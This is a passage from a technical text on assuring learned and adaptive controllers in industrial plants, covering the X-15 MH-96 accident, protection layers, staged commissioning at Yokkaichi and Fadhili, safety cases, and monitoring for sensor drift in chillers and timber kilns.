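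The MH-96 adjusted its own gain in flight, though it was not a neural network. The gain set how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* that the system raised the gain until it detected signs of oscillation, then lowered it. This kept the aircraft responsive at very different speeds and altitudes, and pilots generally rated it at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains. But it also kept the controller close to instability.

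*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) traces the crash to an experiment in a wing-tip pod. One minute after launch, an electric arc in the experiment's motor drive began to disturb the aircraft's electrical system, and the disturbance lasted almost three minutes. Warning lights came on and the aircraft slowly turned sideways. Adams switched to direct control of the small steering rockets but apparently forgot the required step of disengaging the MH-96. The aircraft went into a spin and came out of it upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

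Accounts differ on how much to blame the adaptive controller, the MH-96. Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The MH-96 couldn't recover, but a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof did. Their conclusion that the modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe is too strong, because they had no recorded data from the crash, they assumed the 80% loss, and their simulated aircraft with the MH-96 never came out of the spin, whereas the real one did.

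Orr, Statler and Barshi used reconstructed flight data in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014) and found that power, control and instrument failures had acted together. Barshi and colleagues add that ground control kept reassuring Adams despite clear signs of trouble, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission. But they also conclude that the MH-96's oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented them. The MH-96 was already known to be prone to oscillating near maximum gain.

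A plant's handover should therefore disconnect the learned controller from the valves automatically, so that a busy operator doesn't have to remember a second switch. Adaptive control is still worth considering despite the crash. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive system for the agency's Space Launch System rocket that uses concepts from the X-15's.

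### The shutdown system and the relief valve

If the fallback doesn't stop the rise, the safety instrumented system acts next. For the tank, this could be a separate thermometer and a switch that cuts the heater's power at 90 °C. The owner can assign the system a probability of failing when needed, such as 1 in 200. That figure is valid only if technicians test the system regularly, because a switch that hasn't moved for years can stick unnoticed. Cutting the power must also be enough to stop the danger, so the missing heat source in the barrier example would defeat this system too.

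A shutdown system covers only the hazards its designers foresaw. A learned controller might heat and cool the tank every few minutes to follow electricity prices. The temperature would never reach 90 °C, but the repeated expansion could eventually crack a weld. When a learned controller replaces an old one, engineers should therefore look for new kinds of wear and damage as well as higher temperatures.

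For many vessels, the last protection against overpressure is a mechanical relief valve. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure inside the vessel overcomes it. The valve needs no power, software or electronic sensor, so a bad command can't hold it closed. It can still fail to keep the pressure down if corrosion jams it or if a change in how the plant runs produces more flow than it can handle. For example, if a learned controller raises the concentration in a reactor, a runaway reaction could produce gas faster than the valve can release it. The released material also has to go somewhere safe.

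### Layers of protection and the demand rate

The earlier runaway calculation multiplied how often the trouble starts by the probability that the shutdown system fails. With more layers of protection, engineers multiply by each layer's probability of failure. The reactor's shutdown system acts at 95 °C and fails 1 time in 200. Suppose the reactor also has a relief valve that fails 1 time in 100, and that the vessel bursts if both fail.

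Under the old controller, the highest temperature each day averages 83 °C, with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The learned controller runs the reactor hotter to get more product, so the average is 86 °C with the same spread. If the daily peaks follow a normal distribution, the results are:

| | Old controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the average peak and the shutdown point | 4 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
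| Reactor needs the shutdown system | Once in 86 years | Once in 2 years |
| Shutdown fails and reactor needs the relief valve | Once in 17,000 years | Once in 410 years |
| Vessel bursts | Once in 1.7 million years | Once in 41,000 years |

Running three degrees hotter makes a burst about 43 times as likely with the same shutdown system and relief valve. The original safety calculation may have assumed a much lower demand rate, which is how often the plant needs a safety function. If the demand rate rises above once a year, the function also moves into the high-demand band of the SIL table.

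A monitor and fallback that work nine times out of ten would reduce the demand rate to once in 20 years, which is still about four times the old rate. Steadier control could remove the increase. If the learned controller cut the standard deviation from 3 to 2.25 °C, an average peak of 86 °C would again be four standard deviations below the shutdown point. Running closer to a limit can therefore be safe, but the owner needs evidence about rare peaks as well as the average. Real temperatures often have more extreme peaks than a normal distribution predicts, so the figures in the table are more useful for comparison than for forecasting.

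### Shared sensors

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the reactor's control thermometer sticks at a low reading once in 20 years, and the controller responds by overheating the reactor. If the shutdown system has its own thermometer, the vessel bursts from this cause once in 400,000 years. If both systems read the same thermometer, the shutdown system also gets the low reading and doesn't trip, so the vessel bursts once in 2,000 years.

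The inner guards are especially vulnerable to shared faults. In the tank, the predictive filter, the barrier function and the monitor could all read the same thermometer. If it sticks at 70 °C, all three will allow full power while the water boils, so they count as at most one layer of protection against that fault.

Separate sensors can also fail together. If two thermometers are each faulty 1% of the time and fail independently, both are faulty 0.01% of the time. If 5% of each thermometer's faults come from a cause that affects both, such as a calibration mistake or a shared power supply, both are faulty about 0.06% of the time. Using different sensor types, power supplies and maintenance schedules reduces this risk.

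A learned controller can also adapt to a sensor error. At one chiller site, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, which had a limit of 45 °F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it was if the chiller's sensor was reading 2 °F high. If the main sensor was instead reading 2 °F low, the supply water was actually at 47 °F, and the main sensor would not have shown that it was over the limit.

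Comparing the two sensors would show that they disagreed, but not which one was wrong. An alarm set at a difference of 1 °F would have caught this disagreement. Until someone checks both sensors against a reference thermometer, the guards should use whichever reading is closer to the limit. In this case, that would have kept the chiller's setpoint at 45 °F.

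## Commissioning in stages and deciding whether the evidence is enough

Plant owners usually give a learned controller authority in steps, so that each step provides evidence for the next. The best-known case is a distillation column in Japan, where a policy trained by reinforcement learning has operated two valves for more than four years. Four years without a failure is a good record but weaker evidence than it seems, so an owner also needs tests and protection that doesn't depend on the policy.

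### Six stages

The criteria below would suit a supervisory controller that picks a new temperature target for the reactor every 15 minutes. Engineers should write the criteria down before a stage begins, because it is tempting to relax them once the results are in.

| Stage | Before it starts | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The simulator reproduces plant records under the old controller | The policy stays within limits in every start-up, shutdown and disturbance tested, and beats the old controller |
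| Hardware in the loop (real control hardware, simulated plant) | The limiter and fallback are in place, and the software no longer changes | The system copes with late signals, lost messages and stuck sensors, and hands over to the fallback in time |
| Shadow running (live data, no control) | The controller has a read-only connection to the plant | It has seen every operating mode, and engineers can explain every odd request |
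| Operator-approved advice | Operators know how to record why they refuse a suggestion | Engineers have reviewed every refusal, and accepted advice works at least as well as manual control |
| Limited closed loop | Someone independent has approved the safety case, and any operator can stop the controller | The controller has run for the agreed hours in each mode without breaking a limit |
| Routine use | Named people are responsible for alarms, maintenance and retraining | The controller goes back a stage if the model or the plant changes in a way the evidence doesn't cover |

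Shadow running tests the data connections and shows whether the commands look sensible in real weather and with real sensor faults. It can't show whether the controller and the plant are stable together, because the plant is still responding to the old controller's commands. In the verification example, the reactor's temperature deviation d became 0.9d + u after one step. A policy that always commands u = −2d pushes the temperature in the right direction, and while the old controller keeps d within half a degree, the policy's corrections never exceed one degree. An engineer could watch it for months and see nothing wrong. Once connected, the policy would turn d into −1.1d, so the deviation would change sign and grow by 10% at every step. Starting from half a degree, it would pass the 5-degree limit on the 25th step.

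Shadow running can also make a good controller look bad. A controller that opens a valve in small steps until the temperature falls will keep commanding a wider opening if its commands have no effect.

With operator-approved advice, the plant responds to each suggested value that an operator enters, and the policy's next suggestion takes the result into account. The effects of refused suggestions remain unknown. If operators refuse 5% of suggestions, those are probably the strangest ones.

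The limited closed loop is the first real test of stability, and tight limits make it fairly safe. If a limiter caps each correction at half a degree, the unstable policy settles into a swing of about a quarter of a degree each way, which is harmless and easy to see in the records.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The business belonged to JSR until April 2022. One of the plant's distillation columns separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and sudden rain could upset the balance. PID loops and more advanced software hadn't managed this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

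In a 2026 talk reported by Control Global, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the team chose this column because it didn't want to replace controls that already worked. It looked for a task with frequent operator actions, a clear objective, useful data and a real effect on stability, quality and energy use. This fits the view of process-control specialists Badgwell and Bartusiak, who wrote in *A practitioner’s assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications* that deep reinforcement learning was unlikely to replace PID or model predictive control but could help tune controllers and advise operators during upsets. The column's policy goes further than giving advice, but it took over work from operators rather than replacing a working control loop.

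The project began in August 2020. The control-equipment maker Yokogawa supplied the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa had already tried it on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulated chemical plant (Yokogawa, 2022). For Yokkaichi, the team trained a policy on a simulator of the column, then used past data to check whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. With live data, they also checked whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the commands. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the engineers went back to training.

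The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the butadiene system when it still only gave advice. The test data covered the past year of real operation, and the policy's output had to stay within the equipment's safe operating range. The document also describes a refinery system from ENEOS Corporation that has the further requirement of warning when conditions are outside its training data. The butadiene policy's listed requirements don't include such a warning, although a casebook from METI, the industry ministry that subsidised the project, describes a second AI system that monitored the state of the process.

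For six months, operators reviewed the policy's suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This stage was unusually informative because the policy suggested only four adjustments an hour, so operators had time to consider each of the roughly 17,500 suggestions.

The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited its commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and staff had a plan for an AI malfunction. Sakura reported no manual takeover and no product outside its specification.

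In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, however, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Six months of advice hadn't prepared them for these moves. If operators feel they need permission to take over, an absence of takeovers is weaker evidence, and asking for permission would waste time in an emergency. Staff say that operators have since become comfortable with the policy and learn from its unusual moves.

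A 35-day run in winter couldn't show how the policy would handle summer. Over the following year, the policy coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and with daily changes in the feed. It used about 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's use (Yokogawa, 2023, footnote). By the time of Sakura's talk, the policy had been in routine use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, and the company had attributed no problems to the model.

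It isn't clear how much of the saving came from learning rather than from automation in general. Staff point out that the policy can work both valves at once, which a person can't do. The plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with its existing control software, but none of these accounts compares the policy with another automatic controller on the same column. METI's casebook expected a labour saving of about 70 working days a year. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about one minute for each of the year's 35,000 adjustments, which is plausible.

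### Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several policies trained with the same algorithm control a unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the solution. Yokogawa reported 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. It described these as initial results and said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

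The engineers trained and tested the policies in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until the policies controlled the core of the process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the simulator tests covered a wide range of disturbances and checked how the policies behaved near their limits. The plant's existing interlocks stayed in place.

Commissioning section by section limits the damage from any one mistake, but each new policy changes the conditions for those already running. A policy that performed well for a month beside human operators may behave differently beside another policy that reacts to everything it does, so that month is weaker evidence about the finished system. The Fadhili policies work together on the same unit, and neither account mentions a router choosing among them, so the project offers no evidence about expert routing.

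Neither account gives the baseline for the savings. A gas plant needs more steam when its gas contains more acid, so a simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading. The chiller trials addressed this kind of problem by alternating the two controllers every day. Engineer Live also says the policies can adapt to situations outside their training, but Yokogawa's own definition of the technology claims this only "to a certain extent".

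### Evidence from outside the companies

Both success stories come from Yokogawa and its customers. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, which reports a talk at Yokogawa's own conference. The two government documents describe an early stage of the Yokkaichi project and mostly record what its developers intended or expected. The Yokogawa manager who proposed the project and the head of production engineering at the company that owned the plant had both served on the committee that wrote METI's guidelines for judging AI reliability in plants. Their experience probably made the project safer, but it also means the guidelines weren't an outside check on their work.

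Yokogawa cites a 2018 conference paper and a 2020 journal article on the algorithm, both about a simulated vinyl acetate plant. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara applied it to physical equipment in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*. Two of them worked at Yokogawa and the third at the Nara institute. Searches in late 2026 found no independent or peer-reviewed measurement of the savings at either plant.

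This shortage extends beyond Yokogawa. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, the paper on the Darmstadt trial, reports that very few studies cover real-world use in industrial energy systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that field uses outside games, robotics and language models, including those in building control, are rare and seldom well documented. Those that exist usually let the policy control only a few things and add guardrails against costly experiments, as the Yokkaichi team did.

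The Yokkaichi result deserves weight despite its source, because a company has little reason to keep using a policy for four years if it keeps spoiling the product. The long use is good evidence that the policy is useful, but much weaker evidence about rare, dangerous failures.

### What failure-free hours show

The earlier rule for failure-free tests also applies to running time. If a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, its chance of running for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n. A tester who has seen no failures in n hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

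| Running time without a failure | Upper bound on failures per hour | Average time between failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 days |
| 1 year | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 months |
| 4 years | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 months |
| 34 years | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |

The 35-day run at Yokkaichi can't rule out a controller that fails every 12 days on average, and four years of operation can't rule out one that fails every 16 months. For a function in continuous use, even SIL 1 allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 360 times that limit after 35 days and nearly nine times the limit after four years. A single failure in n hours would raise the bound to about 4.7/n per hour.

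ENEOS Materials doesn't need the policy to meet SIL 1, because the plant has separate safety instrumentation. The four-year bound also includes all failures, while the SIL limit covers only dangerous ones. If no more than one failure in ten were dangerous, the bound on dangerous failures would be 8.6 × 10⁻⁶, just within SIL 1. But the owner would need separate evidence for that fraction, because a record with no failures can't show how many would be dangerous.

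The calculation assumes that every hour is an equally good test, which is rarely true of a plant. If a plant starts up once a year, four years contain 35,000 hours but only four start-ups, and four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% per start-up. An owner should therefore count start-ups, feed changes and sensor faults separately from hours of steady running. The calculation also assumes that the next four years will resemble the last four, which they won't if the plant changes its feed or a heat exchanger fouls.

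Someone also has to notice each failure and count it. A record of no "model-related problems" depends on who decides what caused each problem. If a level sensor sticks and the policy empties the column in response, an engineer could blame the sensor or the policy.

The count has to restart whenever engineers retrain the policy, because the earlier hours were logged with a different controller. Even if the new policy would have given the same command as the old one in 99.9% of the hours on record, it would have given a different command in 35 hours over four years, and the records don't show what would have happened next. Tests of the limiter and the shutdown system still count, since retraining doesn't change either system.

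This matters at Yokkaichi because Yokogawa's accounts are hard to reconcile. Its 2023 announcement lists among the project's benefits that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But its later account describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns, or if the old model would have worked but the team preferred the new one. In either case, the 840 hours come from the earlier version. At the time of the later account, the staff were building another version that would hold the column level within about 2% instead of 5%. If they installed it halfway through the four years, the current policy would have only two years of operation, and its bound would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁴.

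### Building a safety case

A record like this is more useful as part of a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AMLAS is a method for developing a learned component and its part of the safety case together.

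The original method was designed around supervised learning, where engineers can inspect the dataset before training. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, because the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted the six stages:

1. State what the whole system needs from the learned component in order to be safe.
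2. Turn this into requirements that engineers can train and test for.
3. Plan the training, the developers' own tests and a separate verification.
4. Train the policy, and record the design choices, including the reward.
5. Have an independent team look for situations in which the policy fails.
6. Install the policy in the full system, test it in realistic scenarios and log its errors.

Each stage produces a written argument with its evidence, and the engineers return to an earlier stage if the result is bad. The developers don't see the verification plan, so they can't train the policy to pass it. The error log has to record sequences of states, because a crash may result from a move many steps earlier.

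Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, the vehicle reached its goal 60.2% of the time, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones, and collided in 7.6% of missions, so the policy went on to verification. The verification team got similar results from 500 random trials. But when the team started the vehicle close to the obstacle in 250 trials, the success rate was 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones was 23.5 steps. The policy failed verification, and Imrie and colleagues advised going back to the third stage.

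The reactor example shows how a safety case can combine a short record with independent protection. The shutdown system fails 1 time in 200 and the relief valve 1 time in 100, so if they fail independently, one runaway in 20,000 bursts the vessel. If the learned controller causes at most one runaway a year, the vessel will burst at most once in 20,000 years on average, which would satisfy an owner who accepts no more than one burst in 10,000 years.

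Three years without a runaway are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one a year. The four-year record, which was nine times too weak for SIL 1, is therefore strong enough here because the other layers provide most of the protection. A 35-day record is still too short, because it allows up to 31 runaways a year, and at that rate a burst would occur about once in 640 years. Before the first closed-loop run there is no record, so the argument has to rest on the limits and the simulator tests.

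In a short version of the argument, the top-level claim might be that the controller can choose targets between 76 and 82 °C for this reactor, with its present feed, without causing a burst more than once in 10,000 years.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The target always stays in the range and moves slowly | Tests of the limiter with extreme, missing and non-numeric commands | A maintenance screen that bypasses the limiter |
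| Permitted targets don't cause a runaway | Simulator runs with the worst sequences engineers could find, including slow valves | A source of heat that the simulator leaves out |
| The controller causes at most one runaway a year | At first, the limits and simulator tests, and later at least three years of records | Retraining, a new feed or too few start-ups in the records |
| The shutdown system and relief valve work as often as assumed | Regular test and inspection records | An overdue test or a blocked valve |
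| The protective layers fail independently | Wiring diagrams, separate thermometers and separate power supplies | One technician who calibrates both thermometers wrongly |

If the controller contained an expert router, the table would need another row for the claim that even the wrong expert can't cause a runaway within the permitted range. The evidence would come from forcing the router to choose the wrong expert in the simulator.

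### Confirmation bias

Critics argue that safety cases invite confirmation bias. The people who write them want to conclude that the plant is safe, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and examine it less critically. A long, orderly document can then make everyone more confident without making the plant safer.

The vehicle example shows how easily weak evidence can pass. The vehicle was required to spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests compared the average number of steps with this limit. If half the missions took 2 steps and the other half took 30, the average would be 16, even though half the missions broke the limit. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials also doesn't show that the true rate is above 60%, because chance alone can move the result by about three percentage points. The verification team's formal properties, as printed, appear to swap the codes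 for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first one requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. A reader who expects good news will miss this kind of mistake. The results suggest that the team ran the right check and that the mistake is only in the paper.

One reply to the criticism is that an owner who wants to run a controller will be just as biased without a safety case, and nobody else will be able to see the reasoning. Readers can criticize the averages in the vehicle example because Imrie and colleagues wrote the requirement and the results side by side.

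Another reply is to have people argue against the safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. The last column of the reactor's table lists some. Reviewers can then ask for an answer to each defeater instead of judging whether the whole case is convincing. This covers only the defeaters people think of, and a team that forgot a heat source when it built the simulator may forget it again when it lists defeaters.

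Independent verification helps with that, as the tests near the obstacle did. But the verification team worked from the same requirements as the developers and also reported average times, so it repeated their mistake. Independent verification is more useful if the verifiers can also question the requirements, and if their pay and schedule don't depend on the controller going into service.

It also helps to decide in advance what would count as a failure. At Yokkaichi, the team could have decided before the 35-day run whether a worried call from an operator counted against the policy, because after a successful run it is easy to attribute those calls to nervousness.

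## Keeping the controller safe in service

An owner accepts a learned controller based on tests that reflect the plant's condition at the time. Afterwards, sensors drift, heat exchangers foul, suppliers change the feed and operators lose practice. Any of these changes can make a sound controller unsafe, even if its code stays the same. The limits and fallbacks may not respond, because they often rely on the same instruments as the controller.

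### Sensors that drift

A simple software check detects a dead sensor within minutes, because the signal drops to zero or stops changing. A drifting sensor is harder to detect because its values remain plausible, and feedback control keeps the reading near its setpoint, so the drift doesn't show.

In a hypothetical timber kiln, a control loop opens and closes air vents to hold the relative humidity at 60%. The humidity sensor begins to read too high, and its error grows by half a percentage point each day. The loop responds by venting more moist air until the reading returns to 60%. After 20 days the operator's screen still shows a flat line at 60%, but the actual humidity is 50% and the timber is drying fast enough to crack. The only visible sign is that the vents are open wider than before. Averaging more readings would smooth the line but not correct the error, so the operator needs another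 source of information about the air.

In the chiller trials, all the chillers fed a common pipe, so when only one was running, its outlet sensor and the pipe's sensor should have agreed. Luo and colleagues plotted the two readings against each other and found that they sometimes differed. One plot shows a sudden jump where somebody had recalibrated the chiller sensors. A small difference is normal even after calibration, because the sensors sit in slightly different places. The comparison is less sensitive when more chillers run. With two chillers at equal flow, an error of 2 °F in one outlet sensor changes the expected pipe temperature by only 1 °F.

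Recalibrating a sensor can itself make a learned setpoint wrong. The agent at one site had learned to set a chiller to 47 °F because the pipe's sensor then read 45 °F, which was the limit. Suppose the chiller's sensor was reading 2 °F high and a technician corrects it. The same setpoint now produces water at 47 °F, two degrees over the limit, even though the technician did the repair properly. Whoever looks after the controller therefore has to know about a calibration before it happens. Technicians should also record the readings before and after the adjustment, since the difference shows how far wrong the earlier data may be.

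### The kiln trial at RISE

A trial at the Swedish research institute RISE, reported by the trade paper Elektroniktidningen in November 2026, tested whether language-model agents would notice this kind of fault. The agents monitored a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill, diagnosed faults and requested actions within preset limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give wrong readings, none of the models identified the fault. The wrong readings led to timber damage in the simulation, and no alarm went off. Such a mistake would be expensive at a real sawmill, where drying uses more energy than any other step and puts valuable timber at risk, according to RISE's *Simulate the wood drying process with Torksim or Torksim LC*.

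Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or say how many runs there were, how fast the sensor drifted or what else the agents could measure. Searches in late 2026 found no account by RISE. The trial therefore can't show whether the best current models would fail, or how often. The missing detail about measurements matters most, because no model could have found the fault if the agents had nothing to compare the sensor with. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, said similarly that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see.

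RISE is working on giving agents more context, such as what each sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. A list of reasonable values wouldn't have caught the fault in the invented kiln's sensor, which read 60% throughout. Telling the agent which other instruments depend on the same air would help more. The project runs until April 2029 and includes tests in real pilot environments, according to the project page from its funder, Vinnova, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026).

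Agents have done better on other faults. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of a simulated factory with six modules and compared three ways of organising the agents on nine production tasks, some involving hardware faults that raised no error message. Under all three, the agents diagnosed faults although nobody had programmed any fault handling. The type of process may explain the difference from the kiln. Agents can detect a fault in the factory when one module reports that it has passed on a part but the next module has no part, whereas detecting a drifting humidity sensor requires calculating what its reading ought to be.

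The speed of a diagnosis matters as well as its success. In the invented kiln, the real humidity falls another 3.5 points for every extra week that diagnosis takes. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) tests agents on a simulated appliance and examines both whether they reach a diagnosis and how efficiently they do so.

Checking an agent's proposals before they reach the plant is a sensible guard, but it has the same weakness. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), an external validator uses logical rules or a simulation to check every recovery action the language model proposes. *From Detection to Action* (2026) also simulates each plan, starting from the plant's present state and the diagnosed fault. If the kiln's sensor is 10 points out and nobody has diagnosed it, the simulation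 starts with moister air than the kiln really contains. A plan can then pass the simulation but ruin the timber in the real kiln.

### Fouling, cleaning and new feeds

Luo and colleagues explain that mineral scale, biofilms, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and that cleaning restores its efficiency immediately. A model trained before the cleaning will overestimate the clean chiller's power use, so a controller that relies on the model will tend to leave that chiller off. The plant then collects little data that could correct the model. Engineers can collect that data by running the cleaned chiller for a few days, even when the controller would leave it off.

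The software between the controller and the equipment can change too. During the chiller trials, engineers repeatedly improved the program that turned the agent's actions into equipment commands, so the same action could have a different effect from one month to the next. The useful actions can also change with the seasons. In cold weather, some chiller plants switch to "free cooling", which cools the water without running the compressors.

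Feedstock is often the main source of change in a chemical plant. The chemical company Evonik uses models in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, to recommend new operating conditions within seconds when the feed changes. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that the models draw on more than a million precomputed simulations. Daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. The published figure only compares steam use before and after, so other changes at the plant could account for some of the drop. Models of this kind can adjust to any feed the simulations covered, but they can't allow for a fouled column unless the engineers also simulated fouling.

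Demand in data centres changes. Ullah and colleagues cite field evidence that learned cooling controllers get worse as conditions change. They also point out that training large AI models can cause sudden power swings that the facility's own models don't represent.

### A water balance for the kiln

An engineer can check the kiln's humidity sensor by accounting for the water. While conditions are steady, all the water that the timber loses has to leave with the vented air. Suppose the kiln stands on scales and the vents pass 2,000 kg of dry air an hour. At 60 °C and 60% humidity, each kilogram of dry air carries out about 83 g of water. The same air brought in 5 g from outside, so the vents should remove

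2,000 × (83 − 5) g = 156 kg of water an hour

But the scales show that the timber is losing only 126 kg an hour. If the humidity were really 50%, each kilogram of dry air would carry about 68 g of water, and the vents would remove 2,000 × (68 − 5) g = 126 kg an hour, which matches the scales.

Whether a gap of 30 kg is alarming depends on how accurate the other instruments are. Suppose the typical errors, as standard deviations, are 8 kg an hour from the airflow meter, 3 kg from the scales and 2 kg from the outside humidity. If they are independent, the combined error is

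√(8² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 8.8 kg an hour

An alarm at three standard deviations would go off when the gap reached about 26 kg. At half a point of drift a day, that would take about 17 days, which could be too late for the timber.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the airflow meter, and its error is probably much the same every day. The engineer can therefore record the average gap just after a calibration and watch for changes from that baseline. If the meter's error cancels out completely, the remaining uncertainty is √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 kg, and the alarm can go off at 11 kg, after about seven days.

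A gap in the balance doesn't identify the faulty instrument, because a drifting airflow meter or a leaking door would also cause one. When the alarm goes off, a technician should check the kiln with a portable humidity meter. If software adjusted the humidity reading automatically, a faulty airflow meter could make the controller run the kiln incorrectly.

### Choosing monitors

The balance is one of four common kinds of monitor, and each is blind to something:

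| Monitor | What it catches | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing recent inputs with the training data | New seasons, new feeds, vents that stand wider open | Drift in the humidity reading, which the loop holds at 60% | The first cold week of winter |
| Comparing the model's predictions with what happened | Fouling, changed equipment, sensors that no longer fit together | Drift that is already in the training data | An unusual batch of timber |
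| Mass or energy balance | Leaks, and drift in any instrument that the balance uses | Small errors, and errors that cancel out | Warm-up, when conditions aren't steady |
| Redundant sensors | Drift in one of the sensors | Drift in both at once | Sensors in slightly different places |

For the invented kiln, the best pair of checks would be the water balance and a second humidity sensor of a different type. The input comparison would work only if it included the vent position.

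The more signals a monitor tests, the more false alarms it raises. If a monitor tested each of the chiller agent's 50 measurements once a day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per test, it would raise one false alarm every two days on average. Reducing that to one a month would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.07% per test, which would slow the response to real drift. Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If the errors in the kiln's balance are normally distributed and independent from check to check, an alarm set at three standard deviations will go off falsely about once in two years with daily checks, but once a month with hourly ones.

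Automatic recalibration can stop a monitor from detecting slow sensor drift. Ullah and colleagues describe models of production data halls that, after calibration against sensor readings, agreed with them to within a degree. Such calibration is useful when the sensors are accurate, but if software repeats it every night and a sensor drifts slowly, the model will drift too and the prediction error will stay small. Engineers can avoid this by keeping an older copy of the model that they don't recalibrate and use only as a reference.

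### Every new model is a plant modification

Before a plant installs a new version of a learned controller, somebody should describe the change, check its effects and approve it, as they would for a larger pump. This applies even if the only difference is another month of data. Engineers should rerun every earlier test and add one for each fault they have found in service. They should also run the old and new versions on the same records and look at the largest differences between their commands, because an average difference of 0.1 °C could hide a difference of 8 °C during one start-up.

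Someone other than the person who trained the model should approve it. Timo Lindfors of Advania, which sells network services, told the Finnish trade outlet ETN that at some critical sites a second expert already checks the changes people make to industrial networks. Lindfors wants the same check for changes made by AI, and wants the AI to present a plan for undoing each change before making it.

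A rollback plan is harder to write for a plant than for a network. After the recalibration in the chiller example, the previous model would still output 47 °F, because it was trained on readings from the uncorrected sensor. Engineers therefore need to test the old version on current readings before relying on it. If it fails, switching to the conventional controller is safer, though neither option can repair damage already done, such as cracked timber.

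The chiller team instead retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far. This made sense because the team had less than a year of historical data, each day added only about 300 examples, and the facility manager expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks.

Daily retraining doesn't guarantee fast adaptation. Suppose a technician removes a 2 °F sensor error after 60 days. A week later, only 7 of the 67 days of data reflect the correction. A model that doesn't distinguish the days before the correction from those after it will still predict an error of about 1.8 °F. Training only on the last two weeks would fix this sooner, but the model would lose what it had learned from rare start-ups and last winter.

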